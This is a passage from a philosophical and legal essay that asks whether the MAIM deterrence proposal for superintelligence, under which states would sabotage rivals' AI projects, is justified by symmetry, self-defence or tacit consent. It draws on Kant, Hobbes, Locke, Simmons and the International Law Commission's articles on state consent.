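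The two sides of the debate may mean different things by "unilateral". A threat can be unilateral because only one party can make it, or because whoever makes it answers to nobody else. Mutual vulnerability lets both parties make the threat, but each still answers to nobody else. Under MAIM, China and the United States would each decide alone whether the other's project was a bid for dominance, as the United States decided about Iran. A deterrent threat is "coercive" by design, so the question is whether the coercion is justified.

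Self-defence could justify preventive sabotage, but the justification would hold just as well if only one state could sabotage the other. Suppose country A is a few months from completing a system that will let it dominate country B, and B can stop it only by disabling the project. Suppose also that A could disable B's laboratories. Whether B may act depends on how grave and how near the danger is, and whether anything gentler would work. None of this would change if nobody could touch B's laboratories, so B's right to defend itself would be the same. And if A's project is really a harmless medical system, B has no right of self-defence, however exposed its own laboratories are.

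Exposure still matters as evidence. A state that leaves its own project open to sabotage is less likely to be using "defence" as a cover for its own bid, so other states have more reason to believe it. This could matter a good deal in a crisis. But while B's exposure gives other states a reason to trust its claim of defence, that claim still has to be about the threat from A.

The self-defence argument must then be made without symmetry, and Mazarr gives reasons to think it will be hard to sustain. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly from "a thousand incremental steps", so that no single moment gives one side a chance at absolute hegemony. If so, no single project is the mortal threat that self-defence requires. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on projections in which a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they say leaves rivals plenty of time to disrupt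 it. But it also leaves plenty of time to negotiate, and a state that attacks in the first weeks of a two-year process will find it hard to argue that it had no alternative.

Symmetry does affect who may complain. In "Casting the First Stone" (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguishes between showing that an act was justified and showing that a particular critic is in no position to condemn it. A government that has sabotaged its rivals' projects on suspicion can hardly protest when a rival does the same to it. This would leave some of the governments that MAIM involves in no position to complain, but it would not justify the sabotage, since a critic that had not done the same could still condemn it. A leading state that took up Mazarr's pledge and kept it would be such a critic. It would have rejected the right to preventive sabotage for itself as well as for others, so it could complain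 without hypocrisy if a rival attacked.

### A permission that multiplies attacks

Symmetry seems less useful than its defenders would like, and it may make matters worse. In "Preventive War" (2004), the legal philosopher David Luban argues that we should judge a rule about war by what would happen if every state could invoke it. Any state that feared a rival's growing strength could invoke a rule that allowed preventive war. Since governments are partial to themselves and often wrong about each other, such a rule would license far too many wars.

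The rule would also strengthen each rival's case for attacking first, because the other could now attack it for what it might do later. Rehman and colleagues describe MAIM in similar terms. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they imagine each side watching the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

This argument lends some support to having a single enforcer. If only one state may attack preventively, only that state's fears and mistakes can start a war. Few people would conclude that the world should appoint one of the competitors as enforcer. But anyone who defends MAIM by its symmetry has to explain why giving a dangerous permission to more states is better than limiting it to one.

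Hendrycks and Khoja reply to worries of this kind that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that frightened states would attack whether or not anyone had declared it permissible, and that MAIM's red lines and verification would at least restrain them. This is a fair point about what states would do in the worst moments, but it is less convincing about the period before, when a government has to persuade its own officials, allies and public to support an attack. If norms shift as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, persuading them will become easier, and states will probably attack more often as a result.

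The defender can also say that MAIM permits much less than Luban feared. It covers only bids for dominance, only a few states could use it, and most of what it allows falls well short of war. These are real differences, although the last may not hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Attacks can also spread beyond the states that began them. According to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge* (2026), Bahrain insists it is not a party to any conflict, but it counted 808 Iranian missile and drone attacks between 28 February and the emergency meeting it requested after the exchange of strikes in late June.

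Luban would allow preventive war against a "rogue state" whose ideology, record of violence and growing capability together make an attack likely, and defenders of MAIM might try to use this exception. A bid for superintelligence shows growing capability, but they would need other evidence of intent. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state gives "ample confirmation" of its belligerence if it hardens its projects and keeps refusing transparency and talks after its rivals have begun to escalate. But Mazarr recommends that the United States harden and conceal its AI infrastructure for purely defensive reasons, and a nervous rival might find it very hard to tell this policy from a belligerent one.

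### Four rivals and a harmless project

Simple arithmetic shows how a shared permission multiplies mistakes. Imagine five leading states, one of which runs a project that is in fact harmless. Each of its four rivals examines the project separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly condemning it, and any rival that condemns it attacks. The project escapes only if all four get it right, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. So the chance of an attack is

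1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

If only one rival had the permission, the chance of an attack would be 10%. The risk is higher with four because the most alarmed rival decides for all of them, even though none has become more careless or hostile. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this "the unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper and show that it can arise even when everyone involved means well. The risk also grows over time. If there are ten harmless projects, the chance that all ten escape attack is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

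A defender can point out that having more rivals judge each project also catches more real threats. If each rival correctly condemns a dangerous project 70% of the time, one rival alone would miss 30% of such projects, while four acting separately would miss fewer than 1%. Requiring two of the four to agree would keep most of this benefit and avoid most of the mistaken sabotage.

| Who may attack | Chance that a harmless project is attacked | Chance that a dangerous project is attacked |
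|---|---|---|
| One designated rival | 10% | 70% |
| Any of four rivals, acting alone | 34% | 99% |
| Four rivals, if at least two agree | 5% | 92% |

The rules in the last two rows both treat the four rivals equally. They differ in whether a state may act on its own judgement, and the appeal to symmetry gives no reason to prefer either answer. A defender who cares about mistakes has good reason to prefer the rule in the last row, but it would require rivals to share intelligence and wait for each other, which MAIM in its minimal form does not require.

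The 34% assumes that the four judgements are independent. They probably would not be, since governments read the same research, buy information from the same places and share intelligence with their allies. If all four always reached the same verdict, the chance of an attack on the harmless project would fall back to 10%. If they relied on a common source half the time and judged separately the other half, it would be about 22%.

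Correlation also has a drawback. When the judgements are independent, all four rivals wrongly condemn the project only once in ten thousand cases. When the judgements are perfectly correlated, all four do so whenever any of them does, which is one case in ten. Mistakes become rarer but bring several attackers at once, and the agreement of other governments is no longer much of a check. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, several intelligence services believed in the same non-existent weapons, partly because they had drawn on some of the same sources. Correlation only weakens the two-of-four rule in the table, and when correlation is perfect the rule does no better than a single rival would.

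The 10% is made up, and the true figure could be much higher. AI Frontiers argues that states would find it hard to observe a rival's progress towards superintelligence reliably. Preventive attacks may make this harder still. The states most worried about Iran's nuclear programme now know less about it than they did before they attacked in June 2025. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that since the war Iran has given the International Atomic Energy Agency neither information about its declared nuclear material nor access to it, and has told the agency that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat is lifted.

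### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant considered a very similar attack in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He proposed that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would defeat it. For example, he asks whether smaller states may join forces and attack a neighbouring power that has grown large enough to frighten them but has not yet harmed them. He answers that they may not, because announcing this policy would lead the greater power to strike first, and they would have brought on the evil they feared.

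MAIM has to be public to work, but that doesn't show that it passes this test, since an extortionist also needs his victim to know about the threat. A threat that nobody knows about deters nobody, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal in advance when they would resort to severe sabotage. Kant adds a second principle that appears to favour them, which says that policies that *need* publicity to achieve their purpose are in harmony with justice. However, he seems to have had in mind policies that succeed by winning the public's trust.

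Passing the first test proves less than failing it, as Kant points out, because a state with overwhelming power can announce an unjust policy without risking its success. MAIM may not pass even this test. A leading state that hears that rivals will sabotage its project at a certain stage could hide the project, rush through that stage, or disable the rivals' means of attack beforehand. In the nuclear case, a secure second strike removes the temptation to respond in these ways, and Mazarr complains that MAIM "inverts" the logic by institutionalizing the first strike. A defender of MAIM has to hope that the announcement will frighten the leading state into stopping before it tempts that state into any of these responses.

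Kant is more permissive in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, published two years later. He allows that in a state of nature, where no common authority exists to settle disputes, a state may attack a power whose growth menaces it, even if that power has not yet done anything. He bases a right to the balance of power on this, and it is probably the closest any classical author comes to the position of Hendrycks and Khoja. But he also thinks states have a duty to leave the state of nature, so the permission lasts only until they do. And he grants it to the lesser power against the greater. If the United States is ahead, as is usually assumed, the permission would cover Chinese sabotage of an American project and give the United States no matching right.

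## Whether living under a known threat amounts to consent

Kant's permission covers only the weaker power, but consent would have no such limit. If the United States and China had each agreed to let the other sabotage its bid for dominance, neither could complain when the other did so, whichever was ahead.

Consenting to something is more than expecting it or putting up with it. According to the summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, the philosopher defined consent in 1976 as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. A country's data centres are one such place. Steps 2 and 3 of the consent argument claim that the leading states know their rivals could damage these facilities and carry on regardless. Step 4 adds that by carrying on, they have given their rivals the right to damage them.

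### Four kinds of consent

People consent expressly when they say they agree or use a sign that means the same, such as a signature or a raised hand. In both express and tacit consent, someone has actually agreed.

Presumed and hypothetical consent involve no agreement. A surgeon has to stop presuming that an unconscious patient wants a blood transfusion if a nurse finds a card in the patient's wallet refusing one. Hypothetical consent is further removed from the actual person, because it is a claim about what a reasonable person would agree to. The card does not refute that claim, since the patient may not have been reasonable.

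Each kind of consent yields a different version of step 4:

| Version of step 4 | Kind of consent | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The leading states have agreed to MAIM | Express | The absence of any such agreement |
| Nobody objected, so everybody has agreed | Tacit | An objection, or the lack of a fair chance to make one |
| A state in that position surely wants the arrangement | Presumed | Evidence that this state does not want it |
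| A rational state would agree to it | Hypothetical | An alternative that a rational state would prefer |

The claim of express consent is false, since no leading state has signed any such agreement. "They live with it" could mean any of the other three versions.

The word "accept" adds to the confusion. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nuclear states "eventually accepted" that a bold attempt to dominate everyone else risked a preemptive strike. But accepting that something is true only means believing it. A tenant can accept that her landlord will never fix the boiler without agreeing to live without heating.

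States may be willing to consent to MAIM if asked, but that hypothetical consent would not give anyone a right to act. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, before he learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. His hypothetical willingness to sell on Monday does not entitle anyone to buy it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, a government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction might readily promise never to pursue it alone, but its rivals cannot hold it to a promise they never asked for. It is also unclear whether a rational state would choose MAIM. It might prefer MAIM to an unrestrained race, but prefer Mazarr's proposed mutual pledge of restraint to both.

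Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, observes that tacit and hypothetical consent have both seemed untrue to the core idea of willing consent, and examines the philosopher David Estlund's attempt to do better with "normative consent". On Estlund's view, if it would be wrong for you to refuse consent, your refusal has no effect, and you are bound as if you had agreed. A defender of MAIM could use this view to argue that no state may refuse to give up bids for dominance. That may be right, but a state could give up such bids and still refuse to let its main rival judge whether it had kept its word, and it is hard to see why that refusal would be wrong.

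### Hobbes on agreements made from fear

The best classical support for step 4 comes from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that shared danger leads people to make agreements that bind them even when made out of fear. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that people are roughly equal in strength because even the weakest man can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others", so nobody is safe. Each should therefore be willing to give up his right to do whatever he likes, provided that the others do the same. He has to show this willingness by some sign, which can be silence or holding back from an action, as long as it "sufficiently argues the will of the contractor".

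Hobbes holds that fear does not cancel a covenant, his word for an agreement that somebody still has to carry out. A prisoner of war who promises a ransom in return for his life has to pay it, and a weak prince who makes a bad peace with a strong one has to keep it. Hobbes gives a general reason in the chapter *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, where he argues that if fear made covenants void, nobody would have to obey any government, because fear leads people to set up governments. He also holds that an act does a man no injury if he has indicated to the doer that he is willing to undergo it, which is close to step 5.

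Hobbes's account of tacit consent gives a defender of MAIM most of what the consent argument needs. The leading states can all hurt one another, they are afraid, and they hold back from bids for dominance. That restraint might be the sign of consent that Hobbes requires. Mark Murphy argues in *Hobbes on Tacit Covenants* (1994) that Hobbes's version escapes the standard objections because the critics presuppose a different account of covenants.

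However, Hobbes also discusses states, and he finds no covenant among them. He describes kings watching one another like gladiators, with their weapons pointed and "continual spies upon their neighbours". This could pass for a description of MAIM, and Hobbes calls it "a posture of war". In his theory, mutual vulnerability is the condition people are in before they agree to anything. It gives them a reason to covenant, but they still have to make one. He thinks kings feel less need to do so than private people because their forts and guns protect their subjects' industry and so prevent the misery of a war of all against all.

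Hobbes adds that nothing is unjust in such a condition. That would mean the victim of sabotage has no valid complaint. But it would also mean that a state does no injustice if it builds superintelligence and rules the rest, or if it polices everyone else's projects from behind its own defences. Because the argument excuses all three, it cannot show that MAIM is more legitimate than one-sided enforcement.

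His account of conquest supports step 4 even less. A conqueror's right to rule the people he has defeated comes from their covenant, not from his victory. If he keeps a captive in chains, the captive owes him nothing and may justly escape, or even kill him. If he releases the captive on a promise not to run away, the captive has to keep it, because the conqueror has trusted his word. States under MAIM rely on their ability to disable one another's projects, not on one another's word, so they are closer to the captive in chains.

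In the same chapter, Hobbes does derive a promise from helplessness, writing that "every man is supposed to promise obedience" to whoever has the power to save or destroy him. But he is explaining why an infant owes obedience to the person who brings it up, and he presumes the infant's consent. If the rule applied to two states that can destroy each other, each would be the other's subject.

MAIM works only if states leave their projects exposed, but even an express agreement to live under it might not oblige them to do so. Hobbes says that a man can agree to the terms "unless I do so, or so, kill me", but cannot agree not to resist when the killers come, because nobody can give up the right to defend himself. By analogy, a state could agree that its rivals may sabotage a bid for dominance and still be free to harden its data centres against them. Hobbes is talking about death, wounds and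 imprisonment, which are all worse than losing a data centre, but governments that believe their survival depends on the AI race might not see much difference.

### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

John Locke, in the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), accepted much weaker signs of consent than Hobbes did. He thought anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads has tacitly consented to obey its laws for as long as he stays. A state that builds frontier AI under MAIM is similar in one respect, because it enters a field knowing how its rivals are likely to behave.

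Locke's traveller, though, can go home. Locke also insists that consent must be free. He argues that promises extorted by force and without right are not binding, just as a robber does not own a horse that he has forced its owner to hand over. So a defender of MAIM who uses Locke to argue that silence can amount to consent cannot also use Hobbes to argue that consent given out of fear is binding, at least without explaining why Locke was wrong about extorted promises.

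David Hume attacked Locke's idea of tacit consent in "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He asked whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has a free choice to leave his country. Saying that he does, Hume argued, is like saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

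Like the passenger, states under MAIM never chose their situation, but staying safe requires less of them. According to the proposal, they can go on building and using AI as long as they make no bid for dominance, just as the passenger can have a comfortable voyage if he does not try to seize the ship. This demand is more reasonable than a choice between obeying and drowning, but that does not mean states have consented to it. If the captain may stop a passenger from seizing the ship, that is because seizing it would be wrong, and he would have the same right to stop a stowaway who had openly rejected his authority.

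George Klosko argues in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* that tacit consent creates obligations only if people give it knowingly and voluntarily, and that they rarely do. The analogous question for MAIM is whether any leading state has knowingly and voluntarily put its projects within its rivals' reach.

### Hostages that nobody handed over

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling compared the nuclear balance of terror to the exchange of hostages that rulers once used to secure treaties. A ruler who sent his son to live at a rival's court made his promises believable, because the rival could take revenge on the boy if the father broke them. On this comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union each held the other's whole population hostage, in support of a tacit understanding that neither would attack. The political theorist S. M. Amadae finds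 Schelling's defence of mutual assured destruction reminiscent of the reciprocal security that classical liberals sought. Data centres could serve as hostages in the same way, and threatening them would be much less terrible than threatening populations.

Rulers who exchanged hostages consented by handing them over. Citizens came under threat from Soviet and American missiles because the missiles gained the range to reach them, not because any government offered its citizens as a pledge of good behaviour. Most of today's large data centres belong to companies that wanted cheap land and electricity, and the sites' vulnerability to foreign sabotage is a side effect. Suppose two feuding families have each kidnapped a child from the other. Both will treat their captives well, and a long truce may follow. But neither family has agreed to the kidnapping of its own child, and either would be within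 its rights to attempt a rescue.

The truce could become more like an exchange if both families were able to rescue their children but chose to leave them where they were. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "formal understandings" between states not to fortify their data centres, which would make their exposure a choice. At present, states may be leaving their data centres exposed only because protecting them costs too much. One test is whether they would still leave them exposed if protection became cheap.

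Schelling (1980) also suggests, in *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, that a balance of terror can be stable without any agreement. Each side may be able to make its own retaliatory forces invulnerable whatever the other does, and so "we may get stability without cooperation". If so, years of rivals leaving one another alone are poor evidence of an understanding between them.

Elsewhere he does discuss tacit bargains, and some of what he says appears to support step 4. He argues that in a limited war, a government deciding how to answer a new enemy move has to consider what it will have "tacitly acquiesced in" if it does nothing. A series of unanswered acts can thus establish a limit that both sides observe, such as a river that neither army crosses. But these bargains are about restraint. An army that tacitly agrees not to cross a river has given up an option, whereas step 4 requires states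 to have given their rivals permission to attack them.

Schelling also does not claim that such limits have any moral authority. He says that the reasoning behind them is "legalistic and casuistic, not legal, moral, or physical", and that the limits have authority because each side expects the other to observe them. In *The strategy of conflict* he writes that a person can be "trapped" in a role because it is the only one people can identify "by a process of tacit consent". This describes well how expectations settle, and it may well predict how states will behave under MAIM. But being trapped in a role is nearly the opposite of agreeing to it. Bargaining in his sense can even "ignore all rights and privileges", as he writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*.

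### Five conditions for silence to count

Simmons's own example of tacit consent is a board meeting. The chairman announces that there will be a compulsory meeting next Tuesday at 8 am, instead of the usual Thursday, and asks if there are any objections. Nobody speaks, so they have all agreed to come. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* lists the conditions that he thinks a case like this has to meet:

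1. It is perfectly clear that consent is in question, and the person knows it.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. It is clear when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the objector.

MAIM fails the first of these because nobody has asked the leading states for their consent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. Even if they are, a government can know that its rivals might sabotage a project without suspecting that anyone will treat its next data centre as consent to that sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that building superintelligence "is not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation", so a state that starts such a project today has little reason to think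 that it is accepting a penalty.

Other definitions of consent give the same result. According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, the philosopher Joseph Raz required the consenter to believe that her behaviour will change what someone else has a right or duty to do, and that observers will understand it this way. A company that builds above ground because it is quicker does not believe this, and neither does the government that gives it planning permission.

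Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, challenges the idea that people have to know they are consenting. He imagines a board member who was daydreaming when the chairman announced that members had to come on Tuesday. The others may fairly hold him to this, because missing the announcement was his own fault. This might mean that a careless government could consent to MAIM without noticing, except that the daydreamer had joined the board and knew how it took decisions, and the chairman asked for objections. A strategy paper by three private citizens is not an announcement of that kind, even if every foreign ministry has read it. Edward also leaves room for the view that unintentional consent cannot create obligations as serious as a duty to obey the government, and permission to attack a country's laboratories seems at least as serious.

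The second and third conditions are about time. Silence can't become consent until the period for objecting ends, just as a board has decided nothing while the chairman is still waiting for hands to go up. So it isn't enough for a defender to say that states have been free to object since the proposal appeared in March 2025 and still are. If the first act of sabotage ended the period, a state would learn of the deadline only after it had passed.

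MAIM meets the fourth condition better than the others. Governments employ diplomats to make objections and can issue a public statement at almost no cost, so in this respect their silence is more significant than that of Hume's peasant. Silence also has consequences under international law in some circumstances. But a statement does not protect a data centre, and practical resistance is much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground can take three to five times as long and push the total cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars.

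To illustrate the fifth, Simmons imagines a chairman who tells the board that anyone with an objection must cut off an arm at the elbow. The board's silence would not be consent. Whether a state that objects to MAIM faces anything comparable depends on how it objects.

### What dissent would look like

Simmons's conditions are strict, and some philosophers think tacit consent requires less. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent to a system of rule as the absence of active dissent. A defender of MAIM should prefer this view because it does not require anyone to have asked the states a question, but it does require that the states are not already dissenting.

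A state that objected to living within reach of its rivals' sabotage would probably harden its data centres, keep its progress secret or protest in public, and might do all three. Each of these is ambiguous, because hardening also keeps out thieves and terrorists, secrecy protects commercial advantages, and a state may protest against sabotage that it would willingly carry out itself. Still, a state that hardens its data centres only to keep out thieves gives little sign of consenting to sabotage by its rivals.

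The proposal treats two of these signs as provocations. Hendrycks and Khoja think that once a state has shown its belligerence by hardening its projects and refusing to talk, others could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of hardening can cause alarm. The alarm has a strategic basis, since a state preparing a bid for dominance would also want to protect and conceal it. But a state that dissents in the most natural way therefore makes an attack on itself more likely. A state that leaves its data centres exposed because it fears such an attack has not consented.

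This also affects how much anyone can learn from a state's silence. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which evidence can rebut. On this reading silence is a kind of evidence, and its strength depends on how often a state that had *not* agreed would stay silent too. Let *a* be the probability, before looking at its conduct, that a state has agreed. Let *s* be the chance that a state which has agreed stays silent, and *r* the chance that one which has not agreed does so. Then

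P(agreed, given silence) = *as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*r*).

Suppose that a state has a 50% chance of having agreed to MAIM (*a*) and a 95% chance of staying silent if it has (*s*). If objecting is safe, so that only 10% of the states that have not agreed stay silent, then silence raises the probability of agreement to about 90%. If objecting is dangerous and 80% of them stay silent, it rises only to 54%. So the better MAIM deters states from resisting, the weaker their failure to resist is as evidence that they agreed.

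Public protest is safer, but it does not change how the regime operates. Rivals would still act on their own judgement of the risk, and Hendrycks and colleagues make no exception for states that have rejected the arrangement. A chairman who asks for objections is really seeking the members' consent only if an objection would make him withdraw the proposal or put it to a vote.

A defender can answer that many valid agreements involve threats. A customer's payment is valid, for example, even if the customer paid because the shop threatened to sue. In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a threat undermines consent only when the person making it has no right to carry it out. This distinguishes the shop from a robber, but it creates a dilemma for the consent argument. If states already have a right to sabotage bids for dominance, their threats do not undermine consent,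 but they do not need consent to justify the sabotage. If they lack that right, they need consent, but their threats invalidate it.

A settlement is perhaps one way for mutual threats to lead to consent. When a right is in doubt, two companies may each threaten to sue and then settle out of court. The settlement binds them even though both acted under threat and nobody found out who would have won. Two states that disagreed about the right to sabotage could settle in the same way, and the result might well be legitimate. But companies that settle write down the terms and sign them. If each merely refrained from suing for several years, no judge would conclude that it had given up its claim in exchange for the other company giving up its own.

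### Sabotage that nobody can trace

Covert sabotage makes it even harder to treat a state's silence as agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but also note that some cyberattacks leave few overt signs and cause little diplomatic fallout. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM does not depend on attribution. A state might therefore know that the regime exists but be unable to tell when a rival has acted under it.

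The consent argument infers agreement from the absence of objections, but a government cannot object to sabotage it has not noticed. This would not matter if the state had agreed beforehand, just as an athlete who signs up for random drug tests does not have to consent again to each one. But suppose there is no such agreement, and rivals sabotage a country's projects ten times. Its engineers put six of the failures down to ordinary faults. They recognize the other four as sabotage but can trace only two of them, and the government protests about both. An observer who knew about all ten attacks would see no protest about eight of them and might conclude that the country tolerates most sabotage, even though it objected every time it knew whom to blame.

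Without attribution, the victim also cannot check whether the saboteur was entitled to act. Even on the most generous reading, step 4 permits sabotage only by other leading states, and only against bids for dominance. A boxer has agreed to be hit by his opponent but not by a spectator, so he needs to know who threw a punch to know whether it wronged him. A government whose training run is ruined may not know whether a leading state, a smaller country or a criminal gang did it.

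Sometimes, however, a government knows who has acted against it and still says nothing. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson found that rivals sometimes tacitly collude to keep each other's covert operations secret. During the Korean War, American officials knew that Soviet pilots were secretly flying against American ones, but kept this from the public because they feared that disclosure would create pressure to widen the war. Schelling had noticed how much freedom governments have in such matters, remarking in his discussion of limited war that the United States is "not legally obliged to take cognizance of Russian pilots".

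Two rivals can tacitly agree to keep an attack secret without the target consenting to the attack. In the Korean War, the Americans did not give Soviet pilots permission to shoot at them, and they kept shooting back. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that it believed was a nuclear reactor, and did not officially admit it for years. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Both governments had reasons to play the matter down, but it would be strange to conclude that Syria had consented to the bombing.

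A long history of such silences might create a more substantial understanding. If the United States and China repeatedly caught each other interfering with AI projects, and each time chose not to retaliate or complain, both might come to accept sabotage at that level as a normal part of their rivalry. This is probably the closest that rivals could come to tacit consent under MAIM without talking to each other. It would cover only the kinds of interference both had knowingly tolerated, so years of tolerated hacking would not amount to consent to a missile strike on a data centre. But Carson attributes rivals' secrecy about such interference to fear of escalation. A government that stays silent because it fears a wider war is in much the same position as Simmons's board members, who stay silent because objecting would mean losing an arm.

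## What international law accepts as a state's consent

Simmons set his conditions for individual people, and a defender of MAIM could say that states deal with one another less formally than the members of a board do. International law has rules for what counts as consent between states. They concern legality rather than legitimacy, but they are a fair test of step 4 because they show what governments will treat as one another's agreement. International lawyers had to work these rules out because states constantly do things on each other's territory that would be unlawful without permission.

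The standard rules are in the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001), a set of articles with a detailed commentary. The UN General Assembly, which elects the Commission's legal experts, took note of the articles but did not turn them into a treaty. Lawyers still regard most of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and believe the law requires them to.

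### Who can consent, and how

Under Article 20, a state that validly consents to a particular act by another state cannot claim that the act wronged it, if the act stays within the limits of the consent. Such consent allows foreign aircraft to cross a country's airspace and foreign officials to hold inquiries on its soil. It suspends the duty not to do these things without permission only for that occasion. According to *The Notion of Consent in Part One of the Draft Articles* (2014), the Commission adopted this view while Roberto Ago led its work on the subject, and it has since distinguished such consent from the kind that makes a treaty binding.

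A state can usually withdraw a permission more easily than it can leave a treaty. In 2005 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo needed no particular formality to end its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops. If acceptance of MAIM is a permission of this sort, a government could end it with a public statement.

The consent must also come from someone with the authority to give it. Only the head of a diplomatic mission can let the host country's police into an embassy. When Belgium sent troops to the Congo in 1960, the question arose whether a regional authority could consent to their arrival, or only the central government. Most large data centres belong to companies, and Article 20 covers only the consent of states. A company cannot give a foreign government its own country's consent to damage a site, even if it neglects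 security there.

The Commission requires consent to be "freely given and clearly established". A state must actually express it, and others may not presume it on the ground that the state would have agreed if asked. Step 4 therefore cannot rely on presumed or hypothetical consent, which might otherwise have supported some version of it.

Conduct can express consent, however. In 1910 Vinayak Savarkar, an Indian nationalist whom the British were sending to India for trial, escaped from his ship at Marseille. A French gendarme caught him and helped return him to his guards. France objected that the British had violated its sovereignty, but an arbitral tribunal found that France had implicitly consented through the gendarme's conduct. Step 4 needs a precedent of this kind, in which a state consented without any official expressly agreeing. But the gendarme took part in the arrest, whereas a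 state that leaves its data centres poorly defended has not helped anyone sabotage them.

Even clear consent covers only what the state agreed to. A country that lets commercial airliners fly over it has not agreed to flights by military transport planes, and one that accepts foreign troops for two years has not agreed to let them stay for a third.

A state also cannot consent on another's behalf. When Germany and Austria planned a customs union in 1931, Austria's consent could not have released Germany from its duty to respect Austrian independence, because Germany owed that duty to the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles as well. An American company's data centre in the Gulf is on a third state's territory, so an understanding between the United States and China would not permit an attack on it.

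### Consent under threat

Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate a state's consent. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Austria had not consented to its annexation by Germany in 1938, and that any consent would have been coerced and would not have excused the annexation.

The Commission refers to the law of treaties for guidance on such questions. The main rule on force is Article 52 of the Vienna Convention of 1969, under which a treaty is void if it was procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. Before the First World War, lawyers generally accepted treaties imposed by a victor as valid, much as Hobbes accepted covenants made from fear. That changed after states renounced war as an instrument of policy in 1928 and later prohibited the threat or use of force in the Charter.

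Article 52 voids an agreement between frightened states only if a threat that the Charter forbids brought the agreement about. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while aiming thousands of warheads at each other, and nobody thinks those treaties are void. Some governments wanted the rule to cover economic and political pressure too, but they got only the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties' *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which condemns such pressure but does not void the resulting treaties.

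The law is therefore more lenient about pressure than Simmons, who discounts silence whenever objecting would have extremely bad consequences. A state that accepted MAIM because it feared a trade embargo might still be bound. If it accepted because a rival threatened to bomb it, the agreement would be void, and later silence would not make it valid. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that discovers it was tricked into a treaty can lose the right to challenge it by continuing to follow it, but this rule does not apply to treaties obtained by force or the threat of it.

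Article 26 adds that consent cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that the international community as a whole recognizes as allowing no exceptions. The Commission's examples include the prohibitions of genocide, slavery, torture and aggression. A strike that the target had agreed to might not count as aggression, since a government may invite foreign troops onto its territory for a lawful purpose. But a court would probably hesitate to treat a MAIM strike as invited, because a government that invites an ally's troops decides what they are there to do, while under MAIM the rival would decide when to attack and what to hit.

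### When silence counts against a state

A state that stays silent after an injury can lose its legal remedy. Under Article 45, a state may no longer hold another responsible if it has waived its claim or acquiesced in letting the claim lapse. Acquiescence requires more than the passage of time. In the Tagliaferro case of 1903, an umpire admitted a claim 31 years after the injury because the claimant's side had given notice of it immediately. Courts mainly ask whether the other state could reasonably have expected to hear no more about the matter. A state that has not yet been sabotaged has no claim to lapse, so its silence about MAIM cannot be acquiescence of this kind.

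A state can also lose a right by failing to answer another state's claim to it. The classic example is the International Court of Justice's *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), a dispute between Cambodia and Thailand over a temple on their frontier. In 1904 France, which then controlled Cambodia's foreign relations, made a treaty with Siam (now Thailand). The treaty placed this part of the frontier along the watershed and left a joint commission to mark it out. Siam asked French officers to draw the maps. One map, which Siam received in 1908, put the temple in Cambodia, and Thailand later said that this was a mistake. The judges agreed with Thailand that the joint commission had never approved the map, so it was not binding at first.

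Siam's later conduct made the map binding. The interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French for the maps and asked for fifteen more copies of each. In 1930, when he no longer held that office, he visited the temple. A French official received him there with the French flag flying, and Siam did not protest. A Siamese survey of 1934–35 found that the map departed from the watershed, but Siam still produced a map in 1937 that showed the temple in Cambodia. In 1947, Thailand raised several complaints about the frontier before an international commission but did not mention the temple.

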